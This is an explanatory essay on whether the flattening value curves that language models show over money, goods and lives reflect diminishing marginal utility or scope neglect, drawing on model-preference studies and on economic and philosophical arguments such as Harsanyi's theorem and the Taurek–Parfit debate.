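# Diminishing marginal utility and scope neglect in how AI models value money, goods and lives

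## What a flattening value curve is and how it can be explained

Researchers who study the preferences of language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often ask a model to value different quantities of the same thing: sums of money, consumer goods, animals or human lives. The valuations usually rise with the quantity, but more slowly than the quantity does. For money and goods, economists explain this pattern by diminishing marginal utility, meaning that each further unit benefits its owner less. Psychologists call a similar pattern scope neglect, a failure to take in the size of a problem when responding to it. Both explanations predict a curve that flattens, but the flattening is reasonable under the first and a mistake under the second.

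Suppose a model assigns 10 points of value to saving 100 people and 14 points to saving 1,000, on a scale where saving nobody scores zero. The number of people saved rises tenfold, but the value rises by only 40%. The scores alone can't show whether the model is treating each additional life as worth less than the one before, rightly or wrongly, or has barely registered the difference between the two numbers.

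Real measurements look much like this. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, gave seven models thousands of choices between pairs of outcomes and computed a utility for each outcome, a number that is higher the more the model prefers it. For the model Kimi K2.5, saving one tarantula scored −2.30, saving 2 humans scored +1.82, and saving 60 humans scored +2.36. Zhou and Ackerman set the average of all outcomes to zero, so the differences between scores are meaningful but their ratios are not. Going from one tarantula to two people adds 4.12 points, while going from two people to sixty adds 0.54, about an eighth as much.

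### The terms

A *value curve* plots the value someone assigns to a quantity against that quantity. In the invented example, it passes through 10 at 100 people and 14 at 1,000. *Marginal value* is the value one more unit adds, given how many there are already. If saving 101 people scored 10.02, the marginal value of the 101st person would be 0.02. A curve is *concave* if it rises but flattens, so that marginal value falls. The first 100 people add an average of 0.1 points each, and the next 900 add an average of less than 0.005 each.

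Several things can make a value curve concave. *Diminishing marginal utility* means that each further unit of a good benefits its owner less than the one before. An extra $1,000 doubles the savings of a person who has $1,000 but adds only 1 percent to those of a person who has $100,000. *Scope neglect*, also called scope insensitivity, means that a valuation responds too little to the size of what is being valued, as when people offer $80 to protect 2,000 birds and $88 to protect 200,000.

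The word "adequately" presupposes a standard for how fast the value should have risen. For lives, the usual standard is *impartial valuation*, which gives equal weight to each person's equal interest, whoever they are and however many there are. On its plainest reading, saving 1,000 people is worth 1,000 times as much as saving one, so a model that gives 10 points to saving the first hundred people should give 100 points to saving a thousand.

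### Ranking and cardinal value

The idea of falling marginal value makes sense only if the sizes of the differences between values are meaningful, and a ranking gives only their order. The table shows three ways of scoring the number of people saved.

| People saved | Score equal to the number | Score equal to its logarithm (base 10) | Score equal to its square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
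| 10 | 10 | 1 | 100 |
| 100 | 100 | 2 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 3 | 1,000,000 |

Marginal value is constant in the second column, falls in the third and rises in the fourth. All three scores put the outcomes in the same order, so each fits a chooser who always picks the larger number. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point that coherent preferences fix a utility function only up to monotonic transformations, meaning any stretching or squeezing that keeps the order. *Cardinal value* is value measured so that the sizes of differences also have meaning.

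For religions, animal species and countries, Zhou and Ackerman checked whether models always gave a higher score to saving more members of the same group. They used Spearman's correlation, which depends only on order and equals 1 when a larger number always gets a higher score. The average was 0.9998. The models' scores therefore reflect which of two numbers is larger, and if the models neglect scope, the neglect concerns how much larger it is.

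There are two common ways to get from choices to cardinal value. One uses gambles. An agent has what Mazeika and colleagues call the expected utility property if it values a gamble L at the probability-weighted average of its outcomes o:

U(L) = E[U(o)]

Suppose such an agent finds saving 100 people for certain exactly as good as a coin toss between saving 1,000 and saving nobody. If saving nobody is worth zero, then saving 100 people is worth half as much to the agent as saving 1,000, and its value curve is steeply concave. An agent that valued lives in proportion to their number would find the coin toss exactly as good as saving 500 people for certain.

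The other way uses inconsistency. A Thurstonian model, the statistical model behind the Kimi scores, gives each outcome x a mean value μ(x) plus random noise with variance σ²(x), and infers both from how often the chooser picks it:

P(x preferred to y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A gap in means of one standard deviation of the combined noise corresponds to choosing x about 84 percent of the time, and a gap of two corresponds to about 98 percent. Although the resulting numbers look cardinal, they measure strength of preference only if stronger preferences produce more consistent choices.

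### The birds in the oil ponds

The best-known evidence of scope neglect in people came out of the legal dispute over the 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in Alaska. Exxon hired a group at the Research Triangle Institute to examine contingent valuation, the practice of asking people in a survey what they would pay for something that no market sells. Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992) recruited adults at two shopping malls in suburban Atlanta for the study reported in *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*. The questionnaire described migrating waterfowl that died in ponds of waste oil, and a rule that would make the owners cover the ponds with wire netting, which would raise consumer prices. Respondents wrote down the most that their household would agree to pay each year. Economists use the term *willingness to pay* for the most that someone would give up, usually in money,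 to obtain an outcome.

Each respondent received one of three versions at random, in which the netting would save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds a year. The average answers were $80 (288 people), $78 (286 people) and $88 (281 people), respectively, and the median was $25 in all three versions.

Two details somewhat weaken this result. Individual answers varied so widely that, according to the paper, the samples would have needed to at least double for the small rise at 200,000 birds to be statistically significant. A larger survey might have found some response to scope, but nothing close to a proportional one, which would turn $80 for 2,000 birds into $8,000 for 200,000. The questionnaire also described each number as a share of the 8.5 million waterfowl on the flyway, either "much less than 1 percent", "less than 1 percent" or "about 2 percent". Respondents who relied on the share would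 have seen a small fraction in every version.

Exxon had an obvious interest in discrediting such surveys. The researchers report that the company did not influence which topics they chose or how they did the work. They concluded that the survey method was too unreliable for assessing damages, and wrote that the study "does not determine the cause of this failure". A companion experiment, cited much less often, gave an odder result. People offered an average of $144 for response centers that would limit the damage from small oil spills, and $95 for a program that included those same centers and also dealt with large spills.

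Again, different people answered the different versions, which limits what one can conclude about any one person. Random assignment makes the groups comparable, so the averages support the conclusion that changing the number of birds hardly changed the average answer. But nobody in the study was asked to price both 2,000 birds and 200,000 birds. A household that offers $80 for 2,000 birds has made no identifiable error in that one answer, and it might have spread its offers much further apart if it had seen all three numbers.

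A language model's value curve can be steeply flattened when it sees amounts one at a time and nearly straight when it sees them together. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, asked models to rate how it would feel to win or lose sums between £0.20 and £12. They fitted curves in which the rating grows as the amount raised to a power ρ, where ρ = 1 gives a straight line and lower values give a flattening curve. When two of the models saw one sum per prompt, ρ was roughly 0.16 to 0.20, so ten times the money raised the rating by only about half. When the same models rated all the sums together, ρ was between 0.87 and 0.98, and ten times the money raised the rating at least sevenfold. Diminishing marginal utility cannot account for this flattening, because the sums were too small and were the same in both conditions.

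A researcher can also put every version of a question to the same AI model in separate conversations, which avoids having to compare answers from different people. Alexander and Kling (2026), in *Validity Without Ground Truth*, did this with a published survey on water quality, asking six models to advise a household on whether to vote for a cleanup at a given yearly tax. Their minimal standard was that a whole should never be priced lower than a part of it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o put a lower price on a whole region than on the local watershed inside it in five of eight scored comparisons. The two newest models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, passed every scored comparison.

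Alexander and Kling argue that a person who fails this test may simply have cognitive limits, whereas an adviser who recommends paying less for strictly more has made an error. That seems right, and it gives a clear case in which ignoring scope is a mistake whatever the adviser's values. But the test is far too weak a standard for valuing lives. The bird averages pass it if one compares only the smallest and largest versions, because the $88 for the largest is more than the $80 for the smallest.

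### Two opposite mistakes

One mistake people make when they confuse diminishing marginal utility with scope neglect is to excuse a flat value curve over lives as ordinary economics. Diminishing marginal utility concerns how much a further unit benefits the person who owns it. A tenth coat does little for someone who already has nine, but the thousandth person rescued from a flood gains nothing from the earlier rescues and has as much at stake as the first. Dickert, Vastfjall and colleagues (2015) point out in *Scope insensitivity* that applying the economists' curve to lifesaving means caring less about each individual as the number of people in danger grows.

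There is some evidence that people apply diminishing returns too broadly. In two studies reported in *Intuitions about declining marginal utility* (Greene and Baron, 2001), subjects judged the desirability of various distributions of money or life expectancy, and their judgments flattened toward the top of each scale. Subjects also rated the utility of the individual outcomes. These ratings already allowed for the decline, but when Greene and Baron used them to describe the distributions, the judgments flattened again. If $100 gives a person 10 units of utility and $400 gives 20, the units already reflect the decline, so treating 20 units as less than twice as good as 10 discounts the same money twice. The subjects judged distributions rather than numbers of rescues, so the findings apply to lives only by analogy, but discounting the thousandth rescue would be a similar mistake.

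The opposite error is to condemn sensible concavity over money as a bias. A model can sensibly advise a client to prefer a certain $400,000 to an even chance of $1 million, because for most people the first few hundred thousand dollars matter more than the next few hundred thousand. In *The Psychology of Marginal Utility*, Li, Hsee and colleagues (2021) argue that people deciding rationally whether to pursue more wealth must consider how much they already have. People in their experiments gave too little weight to diminishing value. For instance, they took little account of how much they already had when deciding how far to walk to claim a voucher.

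Research on consumers also connects diminishing marginal utility with scope neglect. *System 1 Is Not Scope Insensitive* (Schley, de Langhe and Long, 2020) describes research claiming that product improvements often have diminishing marginal value because quick, feeling-based judgment makes buyers less sensitive to quantities. The paper's seven studies found that this kind of judgment can also produce increasing marginal value, so a concave curve is poor evidence of how people made their judgments.

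### Four processes that flatten a curve

At least four processes can produce a flattening curve, and several may act at once. The simplest is that each additional unit really is worth less. A second refrigerator is worth less to a household than its first, so an accurate measurement will give a concave curve.

A limited budget can flatten the amounts a person offers to pay even when the person's values do not flatten. A household that thinks each bird is worth 4 cents would offer $80 for 2,000 birds, but it may not have $8,000 to offer for 200,000. Budget limits do not explain every case, however. *Determinants of insensitivity to quantity in valuation of public goods* (Baron and Greene, 1996) reports 11 experiments whose results were generally inconsistent with budget limits and with the idea that people pay for the warm glow of taking part.

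Compressed perception of numbers acts before valuation. If the gap between 100 and 1,000 seems no greater than the gap between 10 and 100, a person or model that values lives in strict proportion to the perceived number will still produce a concave curve.

Finally, the flattening can come from the scoring method. If a model values lives in exact proportion to their number and never errs, it will pick 200 people over 100 every time, and 1,000 over 100 every time. An analyst who infers the strength of a preference from its consistency cannot tell, from those two comparisons, a gap of 100 lives from a gap of 900. A logarithmic curve, which Mazeika and colleagues fitted to both lives and other goods, can match flattening from any of the four sources.

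## Why further money and goods are worth less to their owner

Someone with $50 to last the week will probably spend it on food. With $500 they might also pay the electricity bill and repair the car, and with $5,000 they might replace a worn sofa. People who spend sensibly cover their most urgent needs first, so each further dollar buys something less important.

Consumer goods usually lose value faster than money, because people can spend additional money on something new but often can't put additional units of a good to a new use. After a few slices of pizza, a person is no longer hungry. A first kayak lets its owner go out on the water, but a second adds little because one person can't paddle two at once. If the owner could sell the second kayak for $300, though, it is worth at least $300 to them even if they don't want to paddle it. The value of each additional unit of an easily resold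 good therefore falls quickly only until it reaches the resale price, and then falls as slowly as the value of money.

Sometimes an additional item or dollar is worth more than the one before it. A second ski is worth far more than the first, and a tenant who is $50 short of the rent gains more from the fiftieth dollar than from the tenth. Economists usually assume that these exceptions even out over a whole budget.

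### A formula for falling marginal utility

In 1738 the Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli proposed that the benefit of a small gain is inversely proportional to what a person already owns. Adding up these benefits gives a logarithmic utility curve, u(w) = ln(w), where w is wealth. Each doubling of wealth adds the same amount of utility.

Economists now often use a broader family of curves, in which a number γ (gamma) sets how quickly marginal utility falls:

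u(c) = c^(1−γ) / (1−γ), or ln(c) when γ = 1

Marginal utility is c^(−γ), where c is consumption, or what a person spends on living. The formula has constant elasticity, meaning that a 1% rise in consumption lowers marginal utility by about γ percent at any level of consumption. If γ is zero, marginal utility is constant, so utility rises in a straight line with consumption.

If one person lives on $20,000 a year and another on $80,000, the richer one consumes four times as much. An extra dollar therefore adds 4^γ times as much utility for the poorer person as for the richer one.

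| γ | Benefit of an extra dollar at $20,000, relative to $80,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | the same |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 1 | 4 times |
| 1.3 | about 6 times |
| 2 | 16 times |

The 2022 edition of the UK Treasury's Green Book, the government's guide to appraising public spending, uses a γ of 1.3. In a 2006 study, the economist Raj Chetty inferred γ from how people's working hours respond to wages and to unearned income. Using estimates from 33 earlier studies, he got an average of about 1 and found values above 2 hard to reconcile with the evidence.

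Falling marginal utility also makes a gamble less attractive than receiving its average payout for certain. Suppose a person with $50,000 and logarithmic utility is offered a coin toss that pays $50,000 on heads and nothing on tails. The average payout is $25,000, but the person's *certainty equivalent*, the sure quantity a chooser finds exactly as good as a gamble, is about $20,700. The $4,300 difference is the risk premium, the average payout the person would give up to avoid the risk.

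### Why the explanation fails for small sums

If the same person tosses a coin for $100, the risk premium is about 2.5 cents, because utility depends on total wealth, which $100 barely changes. At a wealth of $50,000, logarithmic utility makes a second $100 worth only about 0.2% less than the first. Even with a γ of 2, it is worth only about 0.4% less.

Many people turn down a coin toss that would win them $110 or lose them $100. In 2000 the economist Matthew Rabin showed that falling marginal utility can't sensibly explain this. Suppose it did, and a person would refuse the bet at any level of wealth. Gaining $110 would then matter no more to them than losing $100. The last dollar gained, which is the least valuable of the 110, would be worth at most 10/11 as much as the last dollar lost, which is the most valuable of the 100. Those two dollars are $210 apart, so marginal utility would have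 to fall by at least 9% for every $210 of wealth.

At that rate, a further dollar would be worth at most 39% as much to the person as it is now if they became $2,100 richer, and less than a ten-thousandth as much if they became $21,000 richer. No gain, however large, would add more utility than $2,310 valued at their present marginal utility, so they would never risk losing $2,310 on a coin toss, whatever the prize. Rabin's tighter calculation lowers this figure to $1,000.

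The result holds even if the person refuses the small bet only below a certain level of wealth. Suppose someone turns down an even chance of losing $100 or winning $105 whenever their wealth is below $350,000. With $340,000, they would also turn down an even chance of losing $4,000 or winning $635,670. Hardly anyone is that cautious, so people who refuse the small bets must have some reason other than diminishing marginal utility, such as loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains.

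Rabin's argument assumes a chooser who never errs. *Risk Aversion Reversals* (2026) shows a separate problem with modeling choosers who do err. When economists add random noise to the standard utility curves, the combined models can make implausible predictions for stakes larger or smaller than those in the data. A γ estimated from small gambles is therefore a poor guide to large ones. Ratings of how small gains feel, like those Marks and Vollberg collected, are no better because they depend on how AI models represent numbers.

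### Whose money a model is valuing

Diminishing marginal utility requires an owner who benefits. A language model pays no rent and eats nothing, so its first dollar would meet no more urgent need than its thousandth. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) asked the small reasoning model Qwen3-8B to choose between $20 and $30. The model's written reasoning went back and forth over the fact that an AI can't receive money and concluded that it should answer "Indifferent", but the model then chose the $30.

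If a prompt asks the model to play a person, its choices should accurately reflect that person's utility curve. If the money belongs to a user, the relevant curve depends on the user's wealth. For most users, a sensible adviser would be almost risk-neutral about a $200 bet and far more careful with a pension.

*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) tested whether nine models' choices depended on who owned the tokens at stake. Each model chose between a sure number of tokens and a coin toss for 20 tokens or nothing, on behalf of itself, a human or another AI. A strictly risk-neutral chooser would have a certainty equivalent of 9.5 on the study's scale. Claude Opus 5's was 9.1 when choosing for itself, 8.0 for a human and 9.5 for another AI. GPT-5.6 Sol's was 9.5 in all three cases, and three other models also showed no meaningful difference.

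The extra caution on behalf of humans is much too large to be explained by their diminishing marginal utility. In a version where each token was worth $10 to the human, Opus 5 still had a certainty equivalent of about 7.9 tokens, roughly $16 below the risk-neutral value on a $200 gamble. A person with $50,000 and logarithmic utility would give up about 10 cents to avoid the same risk.

Caution is easier to justify with a pension. Mikaelson and colleagues asked models to choose, on behalf of retired teachers, between a steady fund and a riskier one with a higher average return. Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash were all strongly risk-averse here, although the latter two were close to risk-neutral in most of the other scenarios. According to one of Opus 5's explanations, a surplus would improve benefits modestly, whereas a shortfall would hurt people with little ability to absorb it.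 This reasoning is very close to diminishing marginal utility. But the explanation also cited legal duties, and a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its choice.

When a charity spreads money over equally poor households, the total benefit can grow in proportion to the budget. Suppose it gives $1,000 each to 1,000 households that live on $2,000 a year. Every household starts from the same low level, so the thousandth grant does as much good as the first. With logarithmic utility, the thousand grants together do about 65 times as much good as giving the whole $1 million to one household.

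In practice, the good a charity does grows somewhat more slowly than its budget, because a large charity may run out of equally poor households or have to pay more to reach them. This slowdown comes from a shortage of good opportunities, and it can be slight for a small donor in a large field. A model that valued charitable budgets along a single household's utility curve would badly undervalue large budgets.

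Applying diminishing returns to units of wellbeing requires even more care. A quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, is a year of life weighted by the person's health, so a year in full health counts as one. If a treatment's later stages help a patient less, they produce fewer QALYs. Valuing each additional QALY less would then count the decline twice, the same mistake that Greene and Baron's subjects made with utility ratings.

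### What models' choices over money show

In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) ran the most lifelike test of how a model values income. They showed 2,907 Americans pairs of fictional life stories and asked which life they would prefer for themselves. Each story described work, family, hobbies and death in a few paragraphs, and details such as household income and age at death varied randomly. GPT-5.4 was told it was an adult American and chose between the same stories.

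The human survey comes from a study by Jagelka and colleagues (2026). Luttmer (2024) had outlined it in *Living Large or Long?* as a way to value longevity without relying on the extra pay people accept for taking tiny risks of death. Abdel Haq and colleagues questioned GPT-5.4 before the human results came out, so the model couldn't have memorized them.

The same proportional difference in income affected GPT-5.4's choices 1.27 times as much as people's when the model answered directly, and 0.89 times as much when it reasoned first. These ratios are affected by noise, which was greater in people's answers. By the paper's estimates, people answered as if at random 30% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5.4's direct answers and 6% for its reasoned ones. Adjusting for that alone would bring the ratios to about 0.97 and 0.66, which means the direct answers gave income roughly the same weight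 as people did.

The trade-off between income and longevity was less steady. When GPT-5.4 answered directly, it valued longevity, measured in income, 44% more than people did, a gap that chance could explain. When it reasoned first, the gap was 126%. The results also don't show how quickly GPT-5.4's marginal value of income falls, because the regression assumes that value depends on the logarithm of income and estimates only the size of that effect.

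Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, tried to estimate the shape of models' utility functions. They gave six small open models thousands of choices between lotteries with average payouts of $100 to $1,000, and fitted a range of utility functions to the answers. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the constant-elasticity formula worked best, with a γ of about 0.56, and correctly predicted 83% of choices in a new set.

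The γ of 0.56 looks moderate because Wang and colleagues applied the formula to the prize alone and left out whatever else the owner has. For a person with $50,000, the same caution about prizes of around $500 would require a γ of more than 50. The formula also predicted only 69% of this model's choices when the two lotteries had equal average payouts. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it did little better than chance even on the easier set. The statistical setup allowed only positive values of γ, which ruled out any curve in this family that steepens.

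Wang and colleagues also trained the models on choices generated from a curve with a γ of 1. With the better of their two training methods, the models agreed with 85% to 92% of new choices from that curve. A model's curvature over money can therefore be whatever its developer trained into it, and need not reflect how useful the money is to anyone.

Tak and colleagues found almost no curvature in Qwen3-4B's utility curve when it reasoned in a neutral state. They used the curve u(x) = x^ρ, where ρ corresponds to 1 − γ, and estimated ρ at about 1. The guaranteed amounts on offer ranged from $10 to $100. Diminishing marginal utility predicts a nearly straight line over that range for anyone with ordinary savings.

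They then induced fear by telling the model to act frightened and, separately, by adding a pattern associated with fear to its internal activations. Both methods pushed ρ below 1. In the larger Qwen3-8B, the instruction nearly stopped the model from gambling, so no curve could be estimated. Fear may change how someone chooses without changing what $50 can buy. The fitted exponent reflected a changed attitude to risk, which this kind of analysis cannot distinguish from faster-falling marginal utility.

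Instability also appears without emotional prompting. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked twelve models to choose between investments described by expected return and standard deviation. Assuming a quadratic utility function, they found every model risk-averse. The models ranked the investments consistently, but the strength of a preference could shift when an option moved within the list or when a clearly worse third option was added. This instability undermines any estimate of the utility function's curvature, even if the ranking holds.

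The best candidate for a stable utility of money comes from choices with larger stakes. Mikaelson and colleagues offered models coin tosses that paid either half or one and a half times an average sum, and raised that sum from $10 to $10 million. The table gives each model's approximate risk premium as a share of the average payout. The last column shows the γ that would produce the premium at $10 million, where the prize far exceeds any ordinary savings.

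| Chooser | Premium at $10 | Premium at $10 million | Implied γ at $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 8% | 0.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5% | 15% | 1.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 24% | 1.9 |
| Person with $50,000 and logarithmic utility | almost 0% | 13% | 1 |

At $10 million, all four models imply values of γ close to those economists estimate for people, but at $10, three of them are far too cautious. A person with logarithmic utility would give up 5% of a $10 gamble only if they owned about $15 in total, and 10% only if they owned about $3. Diminishing marginal utility for an owner of ordinary means therefore doesn't explain these models' caution over small sums.

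GPT-5.6 Sol comes closest to the pattern that a real utility for money would produce, with no premium when the stakes are trivial and a moderate one when they are life-changing. Its answers also hardly changed when Mikaelson and colleagues reworded or reordered a small token gamble. But the researchers did not separate the diminishing utility of money from a preference for certainty, and they suggest that the models may be reproducing human caution about high stakes from their training data.

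Two other models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed within 4% of risk-neutral at every stake, which is sensible for $10 but reckless for $10 million. A person with $50,000 and logarithmic utility would take a sure $8.7 million over a coin toss between $5 million and $15 million, so an adviser that held out for nearly $10 million would serve them badly.

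## Whether each further life saved is worth as much as the first

Each rescue benefits a different person, so the thousandth seems to add as much value as the first. It is also unclear who the thousandth person is. A second refrigerator comes second because the household already owns one, but people rescued from a flood have no such order. Listing them alphabetically can put a different person last than listing them by age. Defenders of a flattening curve can reply that it values only the total and treats all the survivors alike. But the value of saving any one person then depends on how many strangers are also safe, which the defenders need to justify.

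### What a logarithmic curve implies

Researchers often fit logarithmic curves to models' choices about lives. Read as a moral view, one such curve gives saving N lives a value of v(N) = ln(1 + N). Adding 1 makes the value of saving nobody zero.

| Lives saved | Total value | Value added by the last life |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 2.40 | 0.095 |
| 100 | 4.62 | 0.010 |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 0.001 |

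The first life counts about 690 times as much as the thousandth. The total also depends on how someone groups the rescues. If ten villages of 100 people each escape a flood, the total is 46.2 when an official values each village separately and 6.9 when the official values all 1,000 survivors together. Two separate rescues of 31 people each would score higher than a single rescue of 1,000, by 6.93 to 6.91.

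A defender could remove this inconsistency by placing every rescue in history on one curve, but the curve would then be almost straight for new rescues. If vaccines alone had already saved 100 million people, marginal value would drop by only one part in 100,000 between the first and last of the next thousand rescues.

The curve can also rank a gamble below a safe plan when everyone in danger has reason to want the gamble. Saving 31 people for certain scores 3.47, while a 50% chance of saving 1,000 scores 3.45. Suppose 1,000 people are in danger and, under the safe plan, lots decide which 31 survive. Each person then has a 3.1% chance of living under the safe plan and a 50% chance under the gamble.

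### From unanimity to a sum over persons

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi published a theorem that turns this complaint into a general argument. Greaves sets out its assumptions in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*. The theorem concerns lotteries over outcomes for a fixed, finite group of people. It assumes that the rankings of lotteries by how good they are for each person, and by how good they are overall, all obey the axioms of expected utility theory. It also assumes a form of unanimity called strong ex ante Pareto. If lottery A is at least as good as lottery B for everyone, A is at least as good overall, and if A is also better for someone, A is better overall.

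From these assumptions it follows that the overall value of a lottery is a weighted sum of its expected utilities for the individuals:

W = w₁·E[u₁] + w₂·E[u₂] + … + wₙ·E[uₙ]

Each weight w is positive, but the theorem does not require the weights to be equal. Two people with the same amount at stake must have equal weights if we also assume equal treatment, meaning that swapping their positions leaves the overall value unchanged. Someone might still give more weight to a child with 70 years ahead than to a person with two, but each person's rescue would be worth the same however many others were rescued.

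The consequence for lives is easy to check by hand. Suppose a rescuer can save 500 of 1,000 people, with lots deciding who they are, or can toss a coin and save everyone on heads and nobody on tails. Each person has a 50% chance of surviving either way. If only survival matters, the two plans are equally good for every person and therefore equally good overall. Expected utility then makes saving 500 worth exactly half as much as saving 1,000, provided it doesn't matter which 500 survive. The same reasoning works for any fraction p of any number N:

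v(pN) = p · v(N)

Choosing p so that pN equals 1 gives v(N) = N · v(1), a straight line.

Critics have questioned each assumption. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 to applying expected utility theory to the overall ranking. If a rescuer can save only one of two people, tossing a coin seems fairer than picking one, yet the two methods rank equally under the theory because each leaves one survivor. Greaves notes that unanimity also looks doubtful to people who value equality in itself. They may prefer the coin toss for all 1,000 because everyone then shares the same fate. But that preference makes saving 1,000 worth more than twice as much as saving 500, so the curve bends upward.

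The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark accept, for the sake of argument, that Harsanyi arrived at a sum, but doubt that it is a sum of wellbeing. The utilities in his theorem come from rankings of gambles, and a person's wellbeing might follow a different scale. Greaves replies that "wellbeing" had no precise scale before decision theory supplied one, which would make the dispute largely verbal. The problem doesn't arise in simple rescues, where each person either lives or dies, because two outcomes are too few to form a curve.

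Giving priority to the worse off does not make each further life saved worth less than the first. Prioritarians apply a concave curve to each person's wellbeing before adding up the results, so a given benefit counts for more when it goes to someone badly off. They don't apply the curve to the number of people, so if 1,000 people face the same loss, each rescue adds the same amount.

### Whether the numbers count at all

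Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, started from the same fact about separate people and drew a very different conclusion. He imagined owning a drug that six people need to survive. One needs all of it, and the other five need only a fifth each. Most people think he should save the five. Taurek would toss a coin to give all six an equal chance, and he would do the same in a choice between one person and fifty.

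Taurek considers what someone could say to David, who needs the whole supply of the drug. If someone tells David that five deaths would be worse than his, he can ask "Worse for whom?" Each of the five would lose one life, just as he would, and nobody would lose five. Taurek would save five valuable objects from a fire rather than one, because together they are worth five times as much to him. With people, he cares about what each stands to lose, and he denies that separate losses add up to a larger loss that anyone suffers.

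Taurek also argued that if David owned the drug, he could keep it without wronging anyone, so a third party must be free to give it to him. Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, rejected this step. David's permission is to save himself at others' expense, and a stranger who gives David the drug is not saving himself.

Parfit also defended the idea of a sum of suffering. A person can sensibly judge that fifty minor headaches would be worse for them than one migraine, even though the headaches never combine into a migraine. Fifty people with one such headache each suffer about as much in total as one person who has all fifty. Taurek had no objection to comparing one person's pain with another's, so it is hard to see why he would add pains within a life but not across lives. He could still hold that the larger total has no moral importance, but he would need to argue for that.

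Parfit ended with an appeal to equality: "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more." In *Each Counts for One*, Muñoz (2024) argues that equality doesn't settle whether more people count for more. Majority rule treats voters equally because swapping two voters' preferences never changes the result, but the same is true of a rule that requires unanimity. Taurek's view resembles the unanimity rule, since no group can outvote even one person with as much to lose.

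Philosophers such as Frances Kamm and T. M. Scanlon argue from equality to saving the greater number by adding that each person's presence should be able to break a tie. If one person is in danger on each side and a second joins the left, a rescuer who still tosses a coin has ignored the newcomer. Muñoz calls this requirement responsiveness and thinks Taurek can reject it without treating anyone as less than equal. Muñoz seems right about the logic, but ignoring the newcomer is a serious drawback of Taurek's view.

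Neither side of this dispute supports a logarithmic curve. The tie-breaking argument shows at most that two lives outweigh one, which is true on both the logarithmic curve, ln(1 + N), and a straight line. Only comparisons that measure how much more the larger group matters, such as Harsanyi's lotteries, can distinguish the two. Taurek's view has no value curve, for a reason given in Muñoz's earlier paper, *The Many, the Few, and the Nature of Value* (2022). On Taurek's view, saving Al is as good as saving Bob, and saving Bob is as good as saving both Al and Cait, yet saving Al and Cait is better than saving Al alone. No set of scores can satisfy all three comparisons. A model that almost always gives the larger group a higher score is not following Taurek.

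Taurek allowed numbers to matter in some public rescues. If islanders jointly buy an evacuation ship without knowing where a future eruption will strand them, they may all agree to send it to the larger group, since that policy gives each of them the best chance of being rescued. They might not all agree if a minority knew in advance that it would always live at the less crowded end of the island. Harsanyi's second argument for utilitarianism relies on similar uncertainty, with an observer who has an equal chance of being any member of society.

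Rob Lawlor argues in *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities* that numbers count, but that a coin toss may be right when the groups are nearly the same size, such as 1,000,000 people and 1,000,001, because the value of giving everyone a fair chance can outweigh one additional life. Someone with this view would choose at random between those two groups but would always save one person rather than nobody. An analyst who inferred values from how consistently this person saved the larger number would conclude that an additional life was worth less to them when the groups were large, even though it had kept its full value.

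Other philosophers limit aggregation only when the harms differ in size. Many people would save one person from death rather than any number of people from headaches. Parfit considered several explanations, including priority for whoever would be worst off, and suggested that the urgency of moral claims may not match the badness of outcomes. *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation* (Zhang, 2024) defends a form of partial aggregation that justifies choices to individuals without directly counting them. Such limits may cap how much headaches can together count against a life, but they give no reason to discount the thousandth death, which is as serious a harm as the first.

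### Caution and fairness when lives are at risk

A rescuer might reasonably prefer saving 400 people for certain to a coin toss for saving 1,000. The coin toss could end with nobody saved, and the rescuer would find it hard to justify that risk to the families. In expected utility theory, this preference requires v(N), the value of saving N people, to be concave. If v(N) is N raised to a power, the rescuer is indifferent between the two plans when the power is about 0.76. The thousandth life then counts about a seventh as much as the first, so even moderate caution implies that later lives count for much less than the first.

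Saving 400 people for certain, rather than tossing a coin to save either 1,000 or none, lowers everyone's chance of survival from 50% to 40% if lots decide who the 400 are. Over 100 such emergencies, the cautious policy saves 40,000 people, while tossing the coin every time saves 50,000 on average and does better than the cautious policy about 97% of the time. A rescuer who valued saving N lives at ln(1 + N) and accepted 31 certain survivors each time would save 3,100 people, which is more than the coin tosses would save only if at most three of the 100 succeeded.

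Someone can also be averse to risk without valuing each further life less. In the philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted version of decision theory, a person can value lives in strict proportion to their number and still give extra weight to the worse outcomes of a gamble. They could treat a 50% chance of the better result as if it were 40%, and so be indifferent between the coin toss and saving 400 people for certain. This departs from expected utility theory, and therefore from Harsanyi's assumptions.

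Fairness provides another argument for curvature. In *Equity and Public Risk* (1980), the decision analyst Ralph Keeney studied the preference for spreading risk evenly across people. Suppose one plan is certain to kill one of two people and spare the other, while a second plan exposes each of them to an independent 50% risk of death. Both plans have one expected death, but the second has a 25% chance of killing nobody and a 25% chance of killing both. Anyone who prefers the second plan because it is more equal, and who expresses that preference as a utility function over the number of deaths, must also prefer an even chance of zero or two deaths to one certain death, which means that the second death adds less harm than the first.

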